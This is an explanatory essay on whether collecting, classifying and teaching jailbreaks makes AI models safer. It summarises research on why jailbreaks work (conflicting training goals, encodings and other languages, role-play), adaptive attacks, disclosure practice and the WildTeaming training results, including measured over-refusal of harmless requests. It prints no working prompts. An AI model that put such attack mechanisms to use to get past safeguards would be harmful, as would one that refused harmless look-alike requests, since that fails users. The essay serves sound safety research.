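# Does cataloguing and teaching jailbreaks make AI models safer?

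## The claim, its terms and what would test it

A jailbreak is an input written to make an AI language model produce what its safeguards exist to prevent. A safeguard is any measure against misuse, such as training the model to refuse, filtering its inputs and outputs, monitoring its users or banning accounts. Jailbreaks for ChatGPT spread on social media soon after OpenAI released it in November 2022, and academics, companies, hobbyists and criminals have worked on jailbreaks since. Some researchers and hobbyists hold that only people who understand the full range of attacks can make a model robust, and that the field should therefore collect, classify and teach jailbreaks. Whether they are right depends on how refusal works, what "understand" means, and a few factual questions that experiments can at least partly settle.

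### How a model learns to refuse

Developers build a chat model in stages. In pretraining, they train it on a vast body of text, much of it from the internet, to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). A model fresh from pretraining will continue almost any text, including harmful text. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a later stage in which people compare or score the model's answers for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and further training pushes the model towards the answers they prefer. OpenAI added a step between pretraining and this stage, in which the model learns to imitate replies written by paid workers. At Anthropic, some workers picked the most helpful answers, while others provoked harmful replies and ranked them. The second group's work was red-teaming,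 which means attacking a system to find weaknesses, either on its defender's behalf or with the defender's consent.

The model learns a tendency to refuse from examples, rather than from a rule someone writes into it. There are far fewer of these examples than pretraining texts.

A jailbreak targets that tendency. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) starts from a prompt P that the model ought to refuse. The attacker submits an altered prompt P′, and the attack succeeds if the model gives an on-topic answer to P. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that obtain the prohibited output. This measure is crude, because *Jailbroken* did not score whether the answers were accurate or useful to a criminal. Xander Davies, whose team tests safeguards with most of the leading AI companies, uses a stricter standard in his recorded talk *State of Jailbreaks*. He is concerned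 with universal jailbreaks, which are reusable, keep working across the many exchanges a harmful project would take, and yield accurate information, so getting a model to say one toxic thing does not count.

People often confuse jailbreaks with prompt injection, in which instructions are hidden in material the model reads. For example, a web page's author might hide a line telling an AI assistant to recommend a certain product, and the assistant reads it when a user asks for a summary of the page. The user is the victim here, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the attacker. Developers want a model to resist injection by keeping its user's instructions separate from the text it is processing, and to resist jailbreaks by recognising a harmful request however the user disguises it.

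### Four premises

The case for cataloguing and teaching jailbreaks rests on four premises:

1. Attackers will find the attacks anyway.
2. Defenders can repair only what they know of.
3. A defence built on known attacks also holds against unknown ones.
4. Sharing and teaching jailbreaks helps defenders more than it helps attackers.

The argument depends on all of them. If defences do not carry over to unknown attacks, a catalogue protects against little beyond the attacks it lists. If sharing jailbreaks helps attackers more than defenders, it makes more sense to collect them in private.

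The people who argue this way start from different premises. Valen Tagliabue, who trained in psychology and cognitive science, breaks models through flattery, pressure and feigned intimacy. According to *«Βλέπω ό,τι χειρότερο έχει γεννήσει η ανθρωπότητα»*, the Greek magazine LiFO's account of a Guardian article, he wants to find the weak points before people with dangerous intentions do, and he reports them to the developer for repair. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini recalls in *Why I attack* that he found easily a hundred flaws in web applications in the early 2010s, and that each time he told the developers and they fixed it. He mostly did not publish the flaws, except for some in open-source software. His experience is therefore good evidence for telling defenders about flaws, but much weaker evidence for telling everyone.

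The best-known advocate of public sharing is Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous jailbreaker. In VentureBeat's *An interview with the most prolific jailbreaker of ChatGPT*, he said he starts on a new model by trying to understand how it "thinks", for instance whether it will role-play or can encode and decode text. Latent Space's podcast episode *Jailbreaking AGI* presents him and a colleague, John V, as leaders of BT6, a group of 28 hackers committed to "radical transparency" and open-source AI security. According to Web Directions' summary of the same conversation, also titled *Jailbreaking AGI*, Pliny called for the data from Anthropic's public jailbreaking challenge to be open to all.

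Wei and colleagues take a middle position. They call open discussion of weaknesses vital, but they shared their results with OpenAI and Anthropic before publishing and left out the exact prompts for their strongest attacks. The practical disagreement is therefore less about whether to study jailbreaks than about who should see them.

### Three things "understanding the full range" can mean

In the most modest sense, cataloguing jailbreaks means collecting known ones, whether or not anyone has sorted them. A developer can then train a model to refuse everything in the collection. In *JailbreakRadar*, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2025) put 160 forbidden questions to nine models, using jailbreaks that included the three most popular prompts from a jailbreak-sharing website. On GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, the three prompts succeeded 99%, 73% and 53% of the time. On Meta's Llama 3, they succeeded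 0%, 2% and 0% of the time. Chu and colleagues suspect that such models have in effect acquired rules for rejecting these well-known prompts.

Oddly, though, the same results show that Llama 3 was less likely to answer a forbidden question when it came with a famous jailbreak. When Chu and colleagues asked the questions without one, their judge counted 39% of the attempts as successes. The natural reading is that the model had learned to recognise the jailbreak better than the harm, so someone who changes the jailbreak may get a different result.

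A static attack stays the same whatever defence it meets, while an adaptive attack changes in response to the defence. The popular prompts from the website are static. Chu and colleagues also tried methods that use a second language model to revise the prompt after each reply. One of these had a 46% success rate on Llama 3. That is only seven points higher than asking plainly, so the figure overstates the attack's effect, but two methods of this sort still had success rates above 15% with all eight of the study's defences deployed. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that stronger adaptive attacks get past defences against both jailbreaks and prompt injections. A catalogue of static attacks can show that a developer has dealt with past attacks, but it cannot by itself show how a model will fare when attackers adapt to its defences.

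In a more ambitious sense, understanding jailbreaks means having a taxonomy, which is a catalogue sorted by rules, for example by the mechanism each attack uses. A taxonomy is meant to prepare defenders for a whole class of attacks once they have seen a few, and to show them where to look next when a class has few known examples. Several taxonomies exist, including one from the industry consortium MLCommons, and they divide attacks differently. Chu and colleagues sort 17 attacks into six classes, mainly by how the attacker produces the prompt. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, use seven classes based on the dominant mechanism, and separately sort defences into five classes by where in the system they act. Peláez-González and colleagues use four classes of attack, based on the weakness in training that each attack exploits.

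Chu and colleagues group attacks that read the model's internal gradients with attacks that have another language model rewrite the request, because both work from feedback. Xu and colleagues put them in separate classes. A defender who trained a model on one of these attacks and hoped to protect it against the whole class would expect protection against the other under the first scheme but not under the second. A taxonomy is a guess about which attacks are alike in how they affect the model, and only a test on attacks from outside the training set can show whether the guess is right.

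The strongest sense is knowing *why* attacks work. To explain this, nearly everyone still starts with the paper by Wei and colleagues, who proposed two causes.

They call one of them competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to be safe, and a prompt can make these aims conflict. A harmless example is an assistant trained both to obey requests about format and to add a caution to every answer about medicines. If a user asks for a one-word answer on whether a tablet can be taken with milk, the assistant cannot do both, and it will follow whichever tendency training made stronger. A jailbreak of this type is written so that refusing would mean breaking another habit that training has strongly reinforced.

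The other cause is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers a far wider range of text than safety training does, so the model has abilities in areas where it has seen no examples of refusal. Suppose the developers of the same assistant gave it examples of the medical caution only in English. If a user asks in Welsh, which the model learned to read well in pretraining, it may answer correctly but leave out the caution.

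Wei and colleagues tested these ideas on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3, all current in the spring of 2023. They tried 30 methods, including controls, on 32 harmful requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own red-teaming material, and labelled the outputs by hand. For two attacks that relied on competing objectives, they also made similar control versions without the conflict. Success on GPT-4 fell from 22% to 6% for one and from 25% to zero for the other. A comparison of model sizes supported mismatched generalisation. The smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly couldn't read requests written in a standard text encoding, while GPT-4's ability to read them made it vulnerable, and it gave a prohibited answer about a third of the time.

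The result that bears most directly on cataloguing concerns Claude v1.3. There is evidence that Anthropic had trained it to refuse harmful role-play, and every role-play attack in the study failed against it. It even refused a harmless control request written as role-play, an example of over-refusal (refusing harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones). But at least one of the other methods worked for each of the 32 requests. Wei and colleagues call this an "adaptive" attack, though they did not revise any methods. They ran 28 methods and counted a success if any of them worked, so the result measures what an attacker could achieve by trying everything on a good list. On a further 317 requests, which they did not look at until they had collected the data, the best three methods taken together succeeded on 96% for GPT-4 and 99% for Claude.

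The percentages come from old models and should not be taken to describe current ones. Wei and colleagues had no access to the training data and say they could confirm their explanation only indirectly. Peláez-González and colleagues call the two causes a prominent hypothesis but say the reasons for failure are not well enough understood. They add a third cause, a lack of robustness in regions where the training set contains some harmful requests but too few. The hypothesis has nevertheless lasted, and *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) presents newer support for mismatched generalisation from attacks that combine techniques a model resists individually.

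Knowing why attacks work is also the kind of knowledge that most helps both attackers and defenders. Wei and colleagues used the two causes they identified to design new attacks, which outperformed the popular ones from the sharing website. A defender can use the same knowledge to decide what to train on. Wei and colleagues advised defenders to make safety mechanisms as sophisticated as the model they protect, since a filter that cannot read an encoding will not detect a harmful request written in it.

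### Can anyone know the full range?

One objection is that there is no complete set of jailbreaks to learn. Wei and colleagues argue this on practical grounds, since simple attacks can be combined in a great many ways and each new skill a model gains may allow attacks that its safety training doesn't cover.

In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) prove that, under certain assumptions, some prompt will always bring out a bad behaviour that training has made rare but not impossible, and that this prompt need not be very long.

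The proof treats the model as a mixture of two sources of text,

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

where P₋ is an ill-behaved component, P₊ a well-behaved one, and α the weight of the ill-behaved part before anyone has typed anything. A score between −1 and +1 says how well a sentence behaves. Now the attacker writes a prompt out of sentences that P₋ would be likely to produce and P₊ would not. The model conditions on what it has read, so each such sentence shifts the odds towards P₋, by a factor of about e^β on average, where β measures how easy the two components are to tell apart. With enough sentences the ill-behaved component dominates, however small α was. If γ is the worst average score that P₋ is sure to reach, then a prompt of

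(1/β)(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

sentences is enough to bring the whole model's expected score below γ + ε, for any small ε.

Because the prompt length an attacker needs grows only with the logarithm of 1/α, making a behaviour much rarer gives defenders little extra protection. For Meta's Llama models, Wolf and colleagues estimate log 1/α at between 18 and 30, and β at between 5 and 20. With β = 5 and ε = 0.1, a behaviour with a weight of about one in 66 million needs a prompt of four or five sentences. A behaviour 160,000 times rarer needs only two or three sentences more.

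The theorem depends on three assumptions. The model must split into two such components, with α above zero, the components must stay distinguishable however long the text grows, and the ill-behaved one must stay ill-behaved whatever the prompt. Wolf and colleagues could not extract components from a real model, so they used a copy of Llama 2, fine-tuned to behave badly, as a stand-in. Prompts from the copy did make the original behave badly within a few sentences. But the behaviours were attitudes, "agreeableness" and "anti-immigration", and the score applies only to the next sentence. Making a model talk disagreeably is very different from what Davies means by a universal jailbreak.

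The theorem rules out preventing jailbreaks entirely by repairing one prompt after another, as long as each repair only makes the behaviour rarer. It does not rule out making jailbreaks harder. The prompt has to reach a certain length, and Wolf and colleagues note that a cap on length could serve as a guardrail. Fixed safety instructions at the start of a conversation lengthen the required prompt roughly in proportion to their own length. In a conversation, the model's own refusals pull it back towards good behaviour, and the attacker has to write more to overcome them. The theorem also concerns only what the model itself will write with its weights frozen, so it does not cover a separate filter that blocks the answer or a company that closes an account after a run of suspicious attempts.

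Wolf and colleagues conjecture that preference training may lower α while raising β, making the bad behaviour rarer but easier to elicit. In their experiments, β was about five times larger in the tuned model than in the one that was only pretrained.

Davies reports that his team has broken the safeguards of every frontier model it tested, but that dedicated engineering has made the attacks much harder. If the most defenders can do is make attacks harder, a catalogue should be judged by how much it adds to the time and skill an attack requires.

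### What evidence would count

One premise is that attackers will find the attacks anyway. Determined attackers clearly exist, and IT Brew's *Research on AI jailbreakers reveals where they go to sell their wares* describes a trade in jailbreaks spread across 4chan, Discord and Telegram. But most of those traders may be copying what a few skilled people found. Supporting the premise requires cases in which attackers quickly and independently found jailbreaks that researchers had kept private. The premise would be weaker if misuse followed publication, with criminals mostly reusing published jailbreaks.

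The premise that defenders can repair only what they know about would gain support if reports of jailbreaks regularly led to lasting repairs, and if defences performed poorly when their makers had not studied attacks. A filter that looks for forbidden content and stops jailbreaks its designers had never seen would be strong evidence against it. Defenders would then need to understand the harm in detail but the attacks only roughly.

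Whether protection extends to unknown attacks is the easiest of the four to test by experiment. A researcher trains a model on all but one kind of attack, then measures the attack success rate on the kind left out (the held-out attack class). A large drop in that rate supports the premise. The drop should also hold against an adaptive attacker, and the model should still answer harmless requests, since a model that refuses everything would pass the test. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) notes that the choice of judge, the person or program that decides whether an attack worked, changes how much robustness a defence appears to gain. Xu and colleagues warn that two attacks with similar success rates may exploit different weaknesses, so an average can hide the one class that still gets through.

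The balance between defenders and attackers is much harder to measure. Researchers can count the repairs that follow a publication and check whether people who learned jailbreaking in an open competition such as HackAPrompt went on to protect systems, but they can rarely count the attackers who read the same material. Xu and colleagues find that work on defences lags far behind work on attacks, partly because an attacker needs only one way in. This is a reason to doubt that open publication favours the defence by default, though not a conclusive one, since one good defence may stop many published attacks. Better evidence would come from following particular jailbreaks after release to see how soon developers blocked them, how often people used them for harm in the meantime, and whether they still worked on the next model.

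## What software security learned from publishing vulnerabilities

People who want jailbreaks published often look to computer security as a model. Security researchers routinely publish vulnerabilities, flaws that let an attacker misuse a program, because they believe this makes software safer. People argued about whether publishing flaws improves security for locks before they did for software, and since 2004 a few researchers have tried to settle the question with data.

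### Picking locks in public

In the early 1850s A. C. Hobbs, an American locksmith, picked locks made by the English firms Bramah and Chubb. Some people thought it wrong to discuss lock-picking openly, because it showed thieves how to steal. Hobbs and Dodd (1853), in *Rudimentary Treatise on the Construction of Locks*, called this view a fallacy. They wrote that "rogues are very keen in their profession" and had known about lock-picking long before locksmiths discussed it. Their argument rests on the premise that attackers will find the attacks anyway.

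Price complained in *A treatise on fire & thief-proof depositories and locks and keys* that Hobbs had "taught every lock-picker in England how to do it". But Price also reported that the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* had explained the method nearly twenty years earlier, and that fortunately very few people knew. If he was right, the episode is a problem for both sides. Thieves had apparently made little use of a method they could have looked up, so Hobbs and Dodd were too quick to assume that rogues already knew it all. But the method still worked when Hobbs tried it, so an encyclopaedia article had not been enough to make the manufacturers change their locks. Public embarrassment was harder to ignore, and even Price advised Chubb to improve his patent soon and "set Mr. Hobbs at defiance".

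### From secrecy to coordinated disclosure

Someone who finds a flaw in software can keep it secret, publish it at once (full disclosure), or report it privately and publish it after an agreed time for repair (coordinated disclosure). Secrecy leaves users dependent on a maker who may do nothing. Full disclosure warns users and embarrasses the maker, but it also informs attackers before a repair exists. Coordinated disclosure gives the maker time to repair the flaw before it is published, and the publication date still puts pressure on the maker to do so.

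Disclosure often needs an intermediary, because several companies' products may share a flaw. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), part of the Software Engineering Institute in the United States, has played this role since 1988. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) describe how it receives reports, coordinates fixes with the affected vendors, and publishes an advisory once the fixes are out. No single vendor can suppress a finding indefinitely. Barton-Cooper and Gleave call the arrangement a hard-won compromise between researchers and vendors, with embargoes that usually lasted a few months. They want something similar for jailbreaks, where reporting channels are still few and restrictive.

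The security researcher Eric Rescorla writes in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004) that by the early 2000s it was no longer common to publish a flaw before a fix was available. Publishing the flaw and the fix together still exposes people, though, because many users are slow to install the fix. Rescorla cites evidence that substantial numbers of machines stayed vulnerable for months after disclosure. He also cites work by Browne and colleagues, who found relatively few intrusions when attackers had only a description of a flaw, and far more once tools to exploit it were available.

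As for the benefits, Rescorla knew of no good data showing that embarrassment had pushed companies to write safer software. He had heard some anecdotes to the contrary.

### Whether finding flaws uses them up

Rescorla asked whether a researcher who discovers a flaw should report it at all. In his model, a report leads the maker to release a patch and a public advisory together. Attackers then go after everyone who has not yet installed the patch, at a total cost C_pub. If the researcher keeps quiet, it may be that nobody ever finds the flaw again, and then it costs nothing. But with probability p an attacker finds it and exploits it in secret for a while, at a cost C_priv, until the secret gets out and the public attacks follow anyway. Reporting reduces the expected damage only if

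p(C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

If secret attacks would do a quarter as much damage as public ones, reporting is the better choice only when p is above 80%.

The chance of rediscovery depends on how many flaws there are. If a program has 30 flaws and people will find 25 of them during its lifetime, any one flaw has about a five in six chance of being found. If it has 3,000 and people will find 25, the chance is under 1%, and a researcher who reports one has mostly told attackers about something they would never have found. Nobody can count undiscovered flaws directly, but if there are few enough that finding some noticeably reduces the number left, people should find fewer in the same code as the years pass.

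Rescorla looked for this decline in the May 2003 edition of ICAT, a US government index of vulnerabilities. He ran separate regressions for Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0, and found no significant trend in the rate of discovery for any of them. He then estimated when each of 1,391 flaws had entered the code and grouped them by year. Of the groups from 1997 to 2000, only the flaws introduced in 1999 showed a clear decline in discovery. When he pooled all the flaws, the discovery rate did fall, but he thought pooling exaggerated the decline. Even at that rate, finding half the flaws would take years (he gives the half-life as 2.5 years in one place and about three and a half in another).

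Rescorla argued that slow depletion doesn't justify reporting, even if every flaw will come out in the end, because harm later is better than harm now. At a discount rate of 3% a year, keeping quiet does less harm unless discovery by an attacker causes at least 12% more total damage than discovery by a well-meaning researcher. At a rate of 12%, the figure is 52%. He doubted that the difference was so large, because secret attacks tend to come to light (he cites an estimate of about a month) while patching takes much longer. He concluded that the evidence did not justify the effort people were putting into looking for flaws, and that some of that effort should go into faster patching and recovery, but he did not claim to have proved that the search was useless.

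Rescorla's argument is weakest in assuming that people find flaws in random order. If everyone finds the easy ones first, a researcher who has just found a flaw should expect others to find it too, however many harder ones remain. Thor Simon (2004) objected on a cryptography mailing list that, in his experience, others were likely to find the same bugs he did. Rescorla replied that independent rediscovery was an open question that had been studied too little. His paper partly concedes the point, allowing that some flaws may be obvious enough for people to rediscover while a large remainder hardly shrinks.

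In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter found the decline that Rescorla had not. They studied the operating system OpenBSD because its developers had long put security first. If even OpenBSD showed no improvement, they reasoned, less careful projects presumably wouldn't either. They also had better data. Rescorla had inferred a flaw's age from the list of affected versions, but they went through the project's archive of code changes by hand to find when each flaw entered the code and when the developers fixed it.

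The study covered 140 vulnerabilities reported from May 1998 to November 2005. Of these, 87 were already in the code at the start of that period. Reports of these old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second, and the 95% confidence intervals (43 to 73, and 18 to 38) did not overlap. A statistical model fitted to the gaps between reports estimated about one report every 20 days at the start and one every 42 days at the end. It also estimated that people had found 68% of the old flaws.

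So the supply of flaws can shrink, at least in a carefully maintained program, but it shrinks slowly. Of the old flaws that people found, half took more than two and a half years to find. Some of the decline may also have come from people losing interest in old code. Ozment and Schechter say they could not measure how many people were looking, for how long or how skilfully. In *Software Security Economics*, Neuhaus and Plattner (2012) found that the number of people contributing security fixes to the Mozilla project rose and fell in proportion to the number of fixes, so the number of fixes may partly reflect how many people were working on them.

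*Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, by Shi, Zou and colleagues, found a similar trend to *Milk or Wine* over a longer period. It extended the OpenBSD data to 2020, covering 263 vulnerabilities, and added 1,630 from the Firefox browser between 2011 and 2020. In both programs, the number of known flaws per million lines of code generally fell from release to release. Some of the fall in the latest releases may be an illusion, because they probably contained flaws that nobody had found yet.

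Newly written code did not follow this pattern. The density of flaws in it jumped up and down, and Shi and colleagues conclude that today's developers do not necessarily write more secure code than their predecessors did. This matters for the idea that a catalogue teaches people to avoid old mistakes. Software security already has a public catalogue, the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list, and a taxonomy to go with it, the Common Weakness Enumeration, which sorts flaws by the kind of programming mistake behind them. Buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for it, are among the oldest entries. They were still the commonest classified type in Firefox and the second commonest in OpenBSD. (The taxonomy is also patchier than one might expect: only 71 of the 263 OpenBSD flaws had a recorded type.)

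Shi and colleagues attribute the persistence of memory errors to C and C++, the languages both programs are written in, which require programmers to manage memory by hand. If they are right, knowing about the mistake was not enough to prevent it, and a safer language would help more than further examples. OpenBSD's developers also added protections that make memory errors harder to exploit, even errors nobody has found. Ozment and Schechter left these protections out of their measurements because they had no unbiased way to score severity, so their figures probably understate how much safer the system became. Designing the protections required understanding how such attacks work in general, which supports studying attacks but does not clearly support publishing every instance.

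Rescorla made much the same distinction. He limited his argument to the routine publication of new examples of known kinds of flaw. He said that research into new kinds of flaw, or into automatic ways of finding flaws and defending against attacks, might well be worthwhile.

### Teaching students to write viruses

In 2003 the University of Calgary announced an undergraduate course called Computer Viruses and Malware, which would also cover countermeasures, law and ethics. ITBusiness.ca noted that, unlike similar courses in the United States and Europe, it would have students create malware for their assignments. IT World Canada reported that the university expected sixteen fourth-year students. John Aycock, who taught the course, told critics in Virus Bulletin's *School without thought* (2003) that he believed a computer professional who wants to stop viruses must also be able to write one.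 Advocates of teaching jailbreaks now make much the same argument.

The anti-virus industry objected to the course. In a joint statement quoted in eWeek's *virus writing course stirs controversy*, two of its professional networks said that nobody needs to write new viruses to understand how they work, because there are plenty on the internet to take apart. Graham Cluley of the anti-virus company Sophos told Times Higher Education that with 80,000 viruses in existence, the world did not need universities adding more. Some companies made clear that they would not hire anyone who had taken such a course, according to the news digest *Univ. of Calgary Defends Decision to Offer Virus-Writing Course* (2003), but the university went ahead with it.

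The critics accepted that defenders should understand attacks, but disputed whether this requires making new ones. The same disagreement applies to jailbreaks, since a student can learn much by studying known jailbreaks and how a model responds to them, without inventing any.

Aycock and his head of department described the precautions in *Creating a Secure Computer Virus Laboratory* (Aycock and Barker, 2004). They modelled the rules partly on those for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. Students spent about a tenth of the course on law and another tenth on ethics before entering the laboratory, and each signed a contract written by the university's lawyers. The room had no network connection to the outside, and students could not bring in phones, disks or laptops. They worked in pairs on machines that would not start a session until both partners had logged in, so that breaking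 the rules would take two people. Every virus had to contain a mechanism that stopped it from running outside the laboratory or after December 2003. Technicians wiped the drives when the course ended.

Aycock and Barker don't show whether the students became better defenders. They put teaching methods outside the scope of their paper and report no measure of what anyone learned. They also had no measure of whether the legal, ethical and social precautions worked, though they said it would be useful to try to get one. By the time Aycock added spam and spyware to the course in 2005, some in the industry had warmed to the idea. EDUCAUSE's *University Offers Spam and Spyware Writing Course* reports that the head of SurfControl, which sold filtering software, said he would rather hire an engineer who already knew how spam worked, though this is only an employer's opinion. In 2008, Virus Bulletin's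 *Malware teaching considered harmful?* observed that the arguments for making students write malware still generally amounted to asserting that it was important.

A fair test would have been relatively easy to run. One group of students would write viruses, another would spend the same hours dissecting existing ones, and both would then try to detect or block viruses they had never seen. Without such a test, the Calgary course shows that a university can teach attacks under strict supervision, but not that this improves defence. It supports open teaching even less, because the precautions were largely controls on who took part and what they could take out of the room.

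### Where jailbreaks differ from software flaws

A software flaw sits in particular lines of code, so Ozment and Schechter could date when each one was introduced and when it was fixed. Even so, the first repair sometimes fails, and finding one flaw often leads to finding related ones. Developers can't fix a jailbreak by replacing lines of code, and further training against one prompt may teach the model to recognise that prompt and little else, as seems to have happened with Llama 3.

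This makes it hard to say what using up the supply would mean. Jailbreaks are practically endless if every wording counts as a new one, and the chance that an attacker will come up with exactly the same prompt as a researcher is close to zero. By Rescorla's reasoning, publishing individual prompts would then do mostly harm. There are far fewer techniques, and different people are likely to find the same ones. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention research by one of them that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple techniques that were already public. Other people using those techniques could probably find some of the same jailbreaks. The case for telling a developer about a technique is therefore much stronger than the case for publishing another example of it, as long as the developer can address the technique as a whole.

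Developers disagree with outside researchers about whether jailbreaks can be repaired the way software bugs can. Google has said that disclosure programmes are the wrong approach to jailbreaks because repairs need "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods let a defender block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. In that case, a jailbreak report could help a developer fix the flaw, roughly as a bug report does. But a fixed embargo of a few months could run out before the developer has a real repair if Google is right.

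Jailbreaks are in one respect easier to deal with than the software flaws Rescorla studied. In his model, much of the harm from disclosure arose because users were slow to install patches. A company that runs a model on its own servers can change the model or its filters for every user at once, which lowers C_pub and makes reporting more attractive. The company also need not announce what it changed, and Rescorla noted that his results change when a maker can fix flaws without disclosing them. This supports reporting jailbreaks privately, but it does little to support making them public.

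Publishing the full text of a jailbreak is also riskier in one way than publishing a description of a software flaw, because the text is already a tool that a reader can paste in and try. Somebody with programming skill usually has to turn the description of a flaw into a tool, which gives defenders some time. Browne and colleagues found that the big rise in intrusions came with tools, not descriptions. An account of the general jailbreak technique without the prompt is closer to an ordinary security advisory.

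Models with published weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which anyone can download and run) are the hardest case. The developer can release a safer version but cannot recall the copies people already have, so a jailbreak will keep working on those copies. Publishing the jailbreak may still add only modest harm, because anyone with the weights can also retrain the model to misbehave, as Wolf and colleagues did with Llama 2. The greater risk is that the same jailbreak also works on other companies' hosted models. If a researcher reports it to only one developer, the other affected companies remain unwarned. CERT/CC's work in sharing repairs among several companies is therefore the part of its work that applies most directly to jailbreaks.

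## WildTeaming: training a model on jailbreaks collected from users

In 2024 anyone could download the weights of Meta's Llama models, but not the examples Meta had used to teach them to refuse. Safety-training sets published by researchers contained few elaborate jailbreaks. To help fill this gap, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *WildTeaming at Scale*, collected jailbreak tactics that chatbot users had come up with, used them to generate a public training set called WildJailbreak, and measured how training on it changed a model. Their study is therefore a fairly direct test of whether a catalogue of jailbreaks can make a model safer.

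### From chat logs to a catalogue

Jiang and colleagues used LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, two public logs of conversations with chatbots. The users had not been asked to attack the chatbots. The researchers selected conversations in which OpenAI's moderation filter had flagged the prompt or the reply, then tried the prompts on Tulu 2, a model with only light safety training. They kept the prompts that drew a harmful answer, about 16,850 in all.

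The WildTeaming researchers read about 200 jailbreak prompts collected from users and defined 35 tactics by hand. GPT-4 then went through the whole set, separated each request from the text disguising it, and listed the tactics used in that text, defining new ones where the 35 didn't fit. This produced 105,438 entries, many of which described the same tactic under different names. Grouping entries with similar definitions left 5,688 clusters.

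These tactics are much narrower than the six or seven classes in the taxonomies described earlier, and some are only matters of style or formatting. The total of 5,688 also depends on how similar two definitions must be to count as one, so it doesn't mean that models have that many separate weaknesses. The number of tactics per prompt is more informative. The users' jailbreaks averaged just over six, compared with about two for prompts in three existing safety-training sets.

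Jiang and colleagues used only single exchanges, so they missed jailbreaks that users built up over several messages. They also missed jailbreaks where the moderation filter flagged neither the prompt nor the reply. They acknowledge that the two logs may not reflect everything real users try.

### Four kinds of example

To turn the catalogue into training data, Jiang and colleagues had GPT-4 write 50,050 plain harmful requests in 13 categories of risk, and GPT-3.5 write a refusal for each. Language models then rewrote the requests, using two to seven randomly chosen tactics in each rewrite. Filters removed rewrites that were off the subject or no longer harmful. This left 82,728 "adversarial" harmful prompts, written in the style of a jailbreak, each paired with the refusal written for its plain version.

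If every training prompt with role-play or strange formatting ends in a refusal, a model could learn to refuse all such prompts, including harmless ones. So about half of the dataset is harmless, with 50,050 plain questions that sound dangerous but aren't, such as how to exterminate household pests, and 78,706 harmless requests that the language models rewrote with the same tactics as the harmful ones. One of these uses invented rules and coded vocabulary to ask why left-handed people might face prejudice at work. GPT-3.5 wrote ordinary, helpful answers to both kinds. The whole dataset has about 262,000 pairs of prompts and replies.

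### What training on it did

Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. They trained the baseline model on about 300,000 examples of general instruction-following, with refusals removed. They trained the main model on the same examples plus 200,000 from WildJailbreak, 50,000 of each of its four kinds. They also trained models without some of these kinds of example.

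The table's first three columns of figures give attack success rates, and the last gives the share of harmless jailbreak-style prompts the model refused. The plain requests come from HarmBench, a widely used test set, and the older templates come from a separate collection of human-written jailbreaks.

| WildJailbreak data added | Plain harmful requests | WildJailbreak attacks | Older jailbreak templates | Harmless look-alikes refused |
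|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 71.0% | 66.0% | 0.8% |
| All four kinds | 3.1% | 1.7% | 14.0% | 1.6% |
| Plain only | 1.9% | 57.5% | 43.7% | 1.2% |
| Adversarial only | 20.8% | 2.5% | 16.0% | 2.8% |
| Harmful only | 5.7% | 0.2% | 36.7% | 54.4% |
| Adversarial harmful only | 32.1% | 1.0% | 44.3% | 54.8% |

With all four kinds of training data, the model stopped answering nearly all of the WildJailbreak attacks and most of the older templates. Over-refusal hardly changed, rising from two of the 250 harmless look-alikes (0.8%) to four (1.6%). The 3.1% for plain requests covers only HarmBench's standard questions. On the full set, which includes requests for copyrighted text, the attack success rate fell from 54% to 9%, but the model still complied with 17% of cybercrime requests.

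The model's general ability barely changed. Its accuracy on MMLU, a broad exam-style test, was 49.5% before and 49.7% after. Its score fell from 35% to 33% on school mathematics and rose from 36% to 39% on coding.

A model trained only on plain requests learned to refuse harmful questions, but still answered more than half of them when they were disguised. Understanding the harm was not enough here, which supports the premise that defenders need to know the attacks. But a model trained only on adversarial examples answered a fifth of the plain harmful requests. It was better at resisting jailbreaks than at recognising harm, much like Llama 3 in the tests by Chu and colleagues.

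Leaving out the harmless half had the largest effect, with the model refusing 54% of the harmless look-alikes. On XSTest, a standard test of over-refusal made up of plain questions that only sound dangerous, refusals of harmless prompts rose just from 8.4% to 10%. That test alone would have revealed almost none of the problem, which mainly affected people who phrase innocent requests in unusual ways.

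The harmless examples also made the model harder to attack. The older templates succeeded 16% of the time when training included both harmful and harmless adversarial examples, and 44% when it included only the harmful ones. This is probably because harmless look-alikes force the model to respond to the request itself, rather than rely on the style of the generated attacks, which fails when someone writes an attack differently. Having fewer examples is unlikely to explain the gap, since 10,000 examples of both adversarial kinds were enough to lower the success rate to 26% in a separate run.

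### How much data it took

To test the effect of quantity, Jiang and colleagues halved the general training data to 150,000 examples and added between 2,000 and 60,000 from WildJailbreak. Adding 2,000 cut the success rate of the dataset's own attacks from 72.5% to 9.5%, and adding 60,000 cut it to 2.3%.

The older templates took more training examples to defend against. They succeeded 75% of the time with no WildJailbreak data, 34% with 2,000 examples and 14% with 60,000. Over-refusal rose from 0.4% to 8.8% with the first 2,000 examples, then fell to 3.2%. A small collection may therefore leave a model overcautious and still fairly easy to attack with unfamiliar jailbreaks.

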